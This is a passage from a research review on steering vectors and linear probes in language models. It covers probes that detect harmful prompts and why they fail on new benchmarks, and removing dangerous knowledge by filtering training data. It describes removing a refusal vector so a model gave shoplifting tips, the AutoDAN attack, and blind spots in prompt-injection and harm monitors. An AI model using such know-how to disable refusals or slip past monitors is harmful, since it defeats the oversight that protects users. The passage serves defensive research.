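| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday,") | 78% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 62% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Analogies | 72% | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Geography | 60% | 0.28 | 1.00 |

These five types differ in format and in their number of possible answers. When Billa compared steering across them, its correlation with the linear score was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. For a fairer comparison, Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts in matching formats, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Billa steered by adding the difference of means, then measured how much the probability of the target word rose.

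On 24 of these sets, the rank correlation between the best linear score and the steering effect was 0.86 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.86 and 0.91 in all five models tested. In Gemma, "Europe" against "Asia" had a linear score of 0.41, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. "Loud" against "quiet" had a score of 0.01, and steering had no measurable effect. The prediction sometimes fails, as it did for "even" against "odd", which had a score of 0.27. Steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01 because the steering vector didn't point towards the word "odd".

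Concepts that score zero and don't steer at all account for part of these correlations. Among sets with a linear score above 0.1, the correlation dropped to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each correlation is based on 9 to 14 sets. The test is therefore better at identifying words that can't be steered than at ranking those that can.

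Billa also ran the test on five Pythia models, which differ mainly in size.

| Parameters | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average linear score | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Average rise in probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Sets with a linear score above 0.1 (of 23) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Correlation of score and effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

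Billa calls the sets in the third row steerable based on their linear score rather than on steering results, and concludes that larger models have more steerable concepts. But the measured effect of steering was as large at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion.

The linear score also helps developers choose which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, it is zero in the first 16 of 26 layers for all five types of question. A vector meant to replace "London" with "Paris" did nothing at the middle layer, where developers often steer. At layer 22, the same vector made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

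### Readable, but not as an output word

A concept is usually called linearly accessible if some linear probe can recover it. Billa's linear score is narrower because it tests only the directions that the model uses to produce words in its last step. If a concept lies along a different direction, Billa's scheme would class it as nonlinear, even though a trained linear probe would find it easily.

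This seems to have happened with geography. The tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction before the output matrix, raised the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. A linear correction alone therefore closes more than half of the gap between 0.28 and 1.00. Billa replies that the correction still leaves a gap, and that the uncorrected score was better for choosing where to steer for four of the five types of question.

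The nonlinear score of 1.00 is also hard to interpret. Gemma answers only 60% of the geography questions correctly, so the small network did better than the model whose activations it used. Gemma may have encoded the answers without outputting them, but the network may also have computed some of them from the country or city named in the prompt. In that case, the score measures what a network can compute from the activations rather than what Gemma has encoded.

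Billa also trained ordinary linear probes, which were at least 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. This supports the claim that an accurate probe does not guarantee that steering will work, but less strongly than it seems, because the probes apparently had to separate prompts with the target answer from all others, and the target was often rare. In the sequence questions, it was the answer to only 10 of 433 prompts, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be about 98% accurate.

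It is unclear how far the method applies to harms, because a single word rarely describes a harm. One of the 25 sets had the answers "dangerous" and "safe", and its linear score in Gemma was zero. This means that the correct word was not the most likely next token at any layer, perhaps because Gemma tended to continue the sentence in another way. Gemma may still be able to tell dangerous things from safe ones.

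Billa tested only one safety behaviour, refusal, in Llama-3.2-1B. Subtracting the refusal vector at layer 13 made the model offer tips on shoplifting, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. But refusal has no single correct word, so Billa replaced the linear score with the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The test therefore supports separation as a predictor, as in Bhattarai and Alhanai's study, but provides little evidence about the output matrix.

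*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) provides counterexamples. It studies function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and then add to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. Some of these vectors made the model do the task with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens decoded them into incoherent lists of words. According to the paper, the vectors encode an instruction that later layers carry out, rather than the answer. A vector that makes a model more cautious or less sycophantic may work the same way, in which case Billa's test could wrongly predict that it will fail.

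### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

A probe separates two groups of activations reliably by giving little weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group. But a steering vector may have to change those same coordinates to move an activation from one group to the other.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. True statements average 2 units higher than false ones on the first number and 1 unit higher on the second, so the difference of means is $v = (2, 1)$. Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 4 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 2/16 and 1/0.25, or (0.125, 4). This probe gives the first number little weight and has an AUROC of 0.93. Using the difference of means as the probe gives an AUROC of only 0.67.

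But $v$ is better for steering than the probe's weights. Adding $v$ moves the average false statement exactly to the average true one. Moving the same distance along the probe's weights changes almost only the second number and goes less than half as far in the direction of $v$.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions that runs from the best probe to the difference of means:

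$$w_\gamma \propto (\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1} v .$$

Here $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances within the groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\gamma$ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large $\gamma$ gives back $v$. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

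For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than to the best probe in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

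Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and the steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the corresponding probe. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance.

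In another experiment, they steered the models towards saying that they did not know the answer to factual questions. The share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 18–44 percentage points when the answers varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points when the model kept repeating the same answer. Steering may therefore work least well where the model most consistently gives the same wrong answer. Random vectors produced a similar but much weaker pattern.

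A probe's confidence doesn't show which inputs will respond to steering. In the medical study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question was −0.002. The study estimates that 88% of the difference between the two sets of examples came from activity that the model also needed for the medical task. Removing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. For refusal, almost none of the difference was shared in this way, which may be why refusal is easy to steer.

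### Steering vectors and dictionary entries

If a steering vector worked by adding one clean concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into a few dictionary entries, including one for the intended concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using four methods of making steering vectors at five layers. The matching entry was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most, but they were nearly at right angles to the matching entries. When simpler vectors matched dictionary entries, those entries were mostly for formatting and syntax.

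The finding shows that a change in behaviour is not good evidence that a vector represents the intended concept, so a developer who sees a model become more cautious can't conclude that the vector represents caution.

A concept may have a direction in the model even if a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no entry for it. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, knew of many London boroughs that had no entry in its dictionary. An entry's label can also be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that supposed reasoning entries can respond to simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning. Quite different vectors can also produce the same behaviour, so a good steering vector need not resemble the concept's own direction.

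### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of two layers in the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of dictionary entries, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

In the steering test, the models had to follow ordinary instructions while expressing a given concept. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept.

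| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, small module that edits activations | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning, small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
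| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Prompting steered far better than either, and its advantage was wider in the larger model, which followed written instructions better. The detection scores are less impressive given that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. Harmful requests are often harder to recognise this way.

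Better training can raise the steering scores. The direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks scored 0.543. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports further gains on the same benchmark from a new training objective, though the gains were smaller in models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

How well steering works also depends on the type of behaviour. Bas and Novak compared difference-of-means steering with simple role-play prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the target trait, from 0 to 100.

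| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. This explanation is plausible, but not all of their results fit it. When they varied the steering strength, personas reached higher peak scores than personality traits. Public figures did worst in both experiments.

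Steering also damaged the answers. Average relevance was 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. As steering strength increased, the trait score first rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence dropped steadily, so a developer can't make up for a weak vector by increasing the strength.

In both comparisons, steering added a concept or trait, but oversight more often needs to remove one. Bas and Novak found that steering could raise a model's tendency to hallucinate more than 60 points above the level prompting reached, which is more obviously useful to an attacker than to a developer.

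## Whether probes for known harms detect unfamiliar ones

A developer can train a probe only on harms for which examples exist. Whether that probe detects a new kind of harm depends on whether the model represents harm in general or only particular harms, such as fraud and malware. Models seem to have some general representation, because probes usually score harmful prompts from an unfamiliar benchmark higher than harmless ones. But a threshold chosen on the old data often fails on the new data, and many probes can't distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one about the same material. Few studies have tested a detector on a category of harm that was absent from its training data.

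### One harm concept or many

Suppose the activation for a harmful request contains a general harm vector $g$ and a vector $c_k$ for its category $k$. All these vectors are at right angles to one another, and harmless requests contain none of them. A developer with equally many examples from each of $n$ categories gets the difference of means

$$v = g + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

As a probe, $v$ gives a harmless request a score of 0. A request from a known category scores $|g|^2 + |c_k|^2/n$, and one from a new category scores only $|g|^2$.

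If every vector has length 1, a probe trained on malware alone scores malware requests at 2 and poison requests at 1. The poison requests still rank above every harmless one, but a developer who set the threshold at 1.5 would miss them all. A probe trained on ten categories scores requests from those categories at 1.1 and requests from a new category at 1, so almost any threshold that catches the known harms also catches the new one. If the model has no general harm vector, a request from a new category scores 0, the same as a harmless one, however many categories the probe was trained on.

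### A shared mechanism for producing harmful text

The best causal evidence for something general comes from removing parts of a model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that support harmful answers. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is higher the less probable the model makes that answer. Setting a weight $W$ to zero changes the loss by roughly

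$$\Delta L \approx -W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

A large positive change means the weight helps produce the answer. The researchers set the weights with the largest values to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and two larger Qwen models sharply reduced harmful answers. In the Llama model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights. The reduction held even when the researchers disabled the model's ability to refuse.

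To test whether different harms share weights, Orgad and colleagues identified weights using one category of harm, removed them, and measured the effect on another category. They first discarded prompts that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights identified using malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pair of categories showed the same effect. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for a harmful category hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

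However, this experiment is about how models produce harmful answers, while a probe depends on how they recognise harm. The pruned models could still largely detect harmful requests and explain their dangers, and detection relied on mostly different weights. A shared mechanism for writing harmful answers therefore doesn't show that models have a shared concept of harm that a probe could read.

Different harms may also depend on the same weights because developers trained the model to refuse them. The mechanism behind harmful output was easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models trained to refuse than in versions without that training. In a series of snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, the separation grew during safety-related training. All the categories tested were standard ones that such training probably covers, so a harm left out of that training might not depend on the same weights.

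### Fifty-five harms along one direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, studied recognition more directly. They trained a separate linear probe in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. They then asked how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors span. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the table of vectors measure how much of it each of a set of perpendicular directions accounts for. In every layer but one, a single direction was enough to satisfy

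$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} \ge 0.95 .$$

If the vectors all had the same length and every pair had the same cosine, that cosine would be about 0.95. The 55 probes therefore pointed in nearly the same direction.

The training data could explain this result without a general harm concept, so it is weaker evidence for one than it appears. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and the harmless examples for every probe came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Every probe could therefore have picked up whatever distinguishes the harmful prompts as a group from Alpaca, including their style and sensitive subjects. If the component shared by all the probes were five times as long as the component specific to each harm, the cosines would be 25/26, or 0.96, even if the shared component had nothing to do with harm.

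The probes' highest-scoring words give some reason for suspicion. The weapons probe and the data-theft probe shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

Shah and colleagues also combined the 55 probes into one detector that flagged a prompt if any of them fired. Its average accuracy was 65% on a mix of school mathematics problems and harmful prompts from another benchmark, compared with 90% for the probes on the kind of data they were trained on. That is a poor result, since harmful prompts should be easy to distinguish from mathematics problems, although some middle layers did much better.

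The dominant direction does affect behaviour, since steering along it cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, from 94% to 50%. But the model also holds the information elsewhere. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes could still classify the prompts accurately.

### Probes that collapse on new data

The most alarming results come from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using harmless examples from Alpaca and harmful questions from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then tested them on three unfamiliar datasets: AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones.

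| Model and harmful training data | Accuracy on own data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTails | 100.0% | 21.7% | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTails | 99.5% | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |

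Wang and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 15 to 99 percentage points. The drop was at least 56 points on the two harmful datasets but sometimes only 4 on Dolly.

Five of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of AdvBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. One plausible reason is that the datasets differ in grammar. AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca can do well by detecting questions, but it will then classify harmful commands as harmless.

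Several further tests suggest that the probes learned surface patterns. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original data, mostly above 95%, so the probes' high accuracy there didn't require detecting anything beyond wording.

In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o reworded the same sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This improvement shows that phrasing mattered a great deal, though odd English such as "make a bread" could itself have raised the scores in the first version.

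The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which are harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Taking activations from a different layer or using a small neural network as the probe did not solve the problem.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly in each of four datasets. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models lack the concept of harmfulness. It doesn't prove that the activations the probes read already contained the answer, because the question may have led the models to compute it.

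### When transfer works

Other choices of training data give much better results. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a direction in each of 12 small models, using 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. The average AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two benchmarks of harmful prompts not used for fitting. That held even when the harmless prompts came from XSTest.

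Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation at the end of each prompt before training the probe, because the probe could otherwise have learned to detect full stops instead of harmful content. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a rule based only on the last character had an AUROC above 0.99.

A probe's threshold can also carry over to new datasets. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a linear probe trained on JailbreakBench caught all 520 AdvBench prompts and 398 of 400 from HarmBench. This transfer may be partly due to shared phrasing, since most prompts in JailbreakBench and AdvBench contain direct verbs such as "make" and "create".

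A probe can therefore transfer well for the wrong reason. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A direction fitted to one style of attack detected another style with 96% accuracy, but it also flagged harmless instructions in the same wrapper 98% of the time. It mainly detected inserted instructions, whether or not they were malicious. When the researchers held the wrapper constant, a separate signal still distinguished malicious goals from harmless ones, so a better-designed training set could have isolated that signal.

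### How ranking can survive when detection collapses

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested transfer across seven safety benchmarks and nine models, training probes on six benchmarks at a time and testing them on the seventh. Probes that combined scores from every layer averaged an AUROC of 0.889 on the held-out benchmark, whether the scores came from a difference of means or a fitted linear boundary. Their own method, Geometry-Lite, summarises how far each prompt lies from the boundary between safe and unsafe at each layer. It averaged 0.898, ranging from 0.763 on BeaverTails to 0.996 on XSTest.

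Two differences explain why Sim and Park report an AUROC of 0.89 while the probe tested by Wang and colleagues catches 1.2% of harmful prompts. Sim and Park trained on a more varied mixture. They also report AUROC, which measures only ranking, while Wang and colleagues measured decisions at a fixed threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores on its training benchmark follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.5 catches 93% of the harmful prompts and flags 7% of the harmless ones. If every score in a new benchmark is 2.5 lower, the centres are −2.5 and 0.5. The AUROC is still 0.98 because the gap between the centres hasn't changed, but the old threshold catches only 16% of the harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to −1 restores the original performance.

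If the scores shift up by 2.5 instead, the old threshold catches nearly every harmful prompt and also flags 84% of the harmless ones.

Interference from other concepts can make a probe's existing threshold wrong for a new benchmark. If all the benchmark's prompts are longer, more formal or phrased as commands, those traits can shift the scores of harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured this kind of failure in four models. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest and set each threshold to catch 90% of its unsafe prompts. At the same thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

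The probes also ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones less reliably on OR-Bench, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, than on XSTest, with 0.88 to 0.93. A new threshold would therefore have helped only partly. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.84 could catch 76% of toxic prompts but would also flag 24% of harmless ones.

Those harmless prompts were designed to sound dangerous. Tsatsos found that the probes, at their default threshold, flagged 29% to 42% of them but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

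A developer can reset the false-alarm rate using only harmless examples, but those examples have to resemble the traffic the probe will monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate on a new source of harmless prompts. The paper warns that curated instruction sets can differ substantially from what real users write.

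Even with the right threshold, a probe can miss most unsafe prompts in harder benchmarks it wasn't trained on. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Geometry-Lite detected 75% of unsafe prompts when its training data included every benchmark. When Sim and Park excluded BeaverTails, ToxicChat or PKU-SafeRLHF, three benchmarks with more realistic or ambiguous prompts, it detected an average of 29% of the unsafe prompts in the excluded benchmark.

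Sim and Park also found that simpler probes lose less of their separation between safe and unsafe examples on hard benchmarks. They measured separation as the gap between the two classes' averages relative to the spread within each class. From training to the three hard benchmarks, the gap fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the fitted linear boundary, but only from 1.06 to 0.95 for the difference of means. The fitted boundary had apparently exploited patterns specific to its training data. In tests on closely matched requests, however, a fitted boundary transferred better than the difference of means.

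### Harmful and legitimate requests about the same material

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether a probe that detects harm in general can distinguish between matched legitimate and harmful requests, which use much the same vocabulary. For example, a security team may need to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, while a criminal wants to adapt the same program for an attack.

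The probes used nearly the same method as Llorente-Saguer's, a difference of means between 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts, then kept it fixed. The broad test compared other AdvBench prompts with the safe prompts in XSTest. The main matched test used 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful request and one for legitimate work on the same topic.

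| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful caught (of 70) | Legitimate blocked (of 70) | Error after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 23% |

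The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests but also blocked most of the legitimate ones. On XSTest, the same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the safe prompts, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have expected almost no false alarms.

The last column shows that threshold drift is only part of the problem. Schwarz chose a new threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on the others, and the two error rates still averaged 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

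Yet within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. A probe can rank each pair correctly and still have no single threshold that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, because scores also depend on the topic. Suppose a malware pair scores 9 for the harmful request and 7 for the legitimate one, and a fraud pair scores 6 and 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate malware request.

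Schwarz calls it an "Entanglement Wall" when a probe ranks examples well across a broad set, does much worse on matched pairs and still makes errors after its threshold is reset. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, which Schwarz had fixed in advance. The results for the two Qwen models were too uncertain to count.

More elaborate probes trained on the same broad data (logistic regression, curved boundaries and small neural networks) blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests, but they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression still improved the AUROC for every model, by 0.015 to 0.097.

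The activations did contain the information. In the three models that Schwarz tested this way, probes trained on matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of matched pairs.

But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 after the same training, and adding the activations to the text did not clearly improve the result. Language models had drafted the pairs, so the harmful and legitimate requests may have differed consistently in wording. It is therefore unclear how well the probes would work on requests from real users.

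Better training data helped even without matched pairs. Schwarz assembled about 4,000 prompts from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and built probes that corrected for variation within the classes. With thresholds carried over unchanged, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main test and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On three other sets of pairs, they blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. Other things also changed, including the token positions the probes read, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

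Schwarz's labels come from one person's judgement. An automated judge agreed with 94% of them, and dropping the disputed labels hardly changed the figures, so they don't explain the result. The matching of requests was imperfect, as the judge agreed that the two requests in a pair had a similar form in only 72% of cases.

No probe could always determine from the request alone whether an investigation is authorised, because two people can type the same words when only one of them has authorisation.

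### What a new benchmark leaves untested

Wang and colleagues, Sim and Park and Llorente-Saguer all tested probes on new benchmarks, but new benchmarks don't necessarily contain new harms. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench cover many of the same subjects, including hacking, weapons and fraud. A probe that fails to transfer between them may be failing because the requests are phrased differently, and one that succeeds may have been trained on the same harms.

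Whether a prompt is harmful also tends to correlate with which dataset it came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 17 datasets to test classifiers on sources missing from their training data. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier trained on such a collection can get many labels right just by recognising a prompt's source.

An experiment is more relevant here if it removes every example of a category from training and then tests on that category. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does this for a classifier that reads text rather than activations, leaving out four randomly chosen topics of the 14 risk topics in WildGuardMix. Accuracy on three of the four stayed close to that of a classifier trained on all 14, but accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%.

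Copyright was also among the weakest categories for the main detector in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, although the linear probe in the same study handled it well. A request to reproduce a song's lyrics has little in common with a request to build a bomb, either in its wording or in the harm it does. If a general harm concept mostly reflects violence and crime, it should fail first on harms that don't resemble them. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two studies, which used different detectors.

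Recognising that a harm is new is a separate ability, which would help developers decide where to collect examples. *ProGuard* (2025) removes half the categories from a list of harms and tests whether safety classifiers can determine if unsafe content belongs to one of the remaining categories. Most did this poorly.

A convincing test of probes would leave one category of harm out of training at a time, set the detection threshold before testing on that category, and include legitimate requests about the same subject. Without those requests, a probe that responds to any sensitive subject would pass.

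Such a test would still use harms that are new to the probe but not to the model. Llama and Qwen were almost certainly trained on text about copyright, malware and fraud, so even a probe that generalised perfectly across these categories might fail on a threat that was absent from the model's training data.

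## Harms the model has little or no knowledge of

A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous facts by removing the texts that contain them before training. Models trained this way do badly on questions about the removed subject, but a linear probe can still detect when a text is about that subject. Probes on these models are worse at distinguishing one part of the subject from another, which is closer to what a harm detector has to do. A model can also gain the missing knowledge later, from further training or from the prompt, and a probe trained beforehand may not detect the representations that form then.

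### Taking biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

A language model compiled a list of blocked terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 specialist documents. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to restore the removed documents it classified as harmless.

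O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself, such as which viruses can carry genes into cells that aren't dividing. On the standard multiple-choice test for this, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not drop.

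A model with low scores could still have the knowledge being tested. Further training is a good way to find out, because suppressed knowledge tends to come back quickly. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps of training on dangerous text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of such text. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. These results are better evidence that the knowledge is missing than a failed probe would be.

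O'Brien and colleagues also wrote false biology documents and mixed them into the final stage of training, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge even further. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that text that sounded like biology, even if it was wrong, helped the models to guess.

These experiments measured knowledge in models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results provide little evidence about whether a filtered model would recognise a dangerous request or refuse it.

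### Recognising a subject the model never learned

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted models that knew biology but not medicine, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford removed single tokens as well as whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from occasional French phrases on English web pages. To find the medical tokens, they labeled a sample of text using 600 medical entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then trained a small classifier on the labels. In one version of the experiment, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

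The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about equally well in other subjects. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

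Yet the filtered models' activations still distinguished medical tokens from others, even though the models had very little medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model to separate the two kinds of token, using about 2 million labelled examples. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

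However, probes on the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford think the models mainly separate tokens they trained on from tokens they didn't.

Suppose one number in the activation measures unfamiliarity, and is 1 for text on a subject missing from training and 0 for everything else. A probe that reads this number would produce both results. It would separate medicine from history perfectly but give neurology and infectious disease the same score. It would also give a score of 1 to a harmless subject missing from training. Rathi and Radford compared medical text only with text on subjects that the filter had kept, so their experiment doesn't show how often such a probe would raise false alarms on other unfamiliar material.

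If a harm-detection probe responds to unfamiliarity, it will give similar scores to a dangerous question and a legitimate one about the same pathogen, because both belong to a subject missing from the model's training. Schwarz found that probes on ordinary models already block most legitimate requests from the same field as the harmful ones. Removing that field from training would probably make this worse, but nobody seems to have run Schwarz's test on a filtered model.

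### Refusing without understanding

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to refuse. The training set contained common health questions, each followed by a one-sentence refusal, and ordinary instructions, each followed by a normal answer. They then tested the models on new prompts of both kinds.

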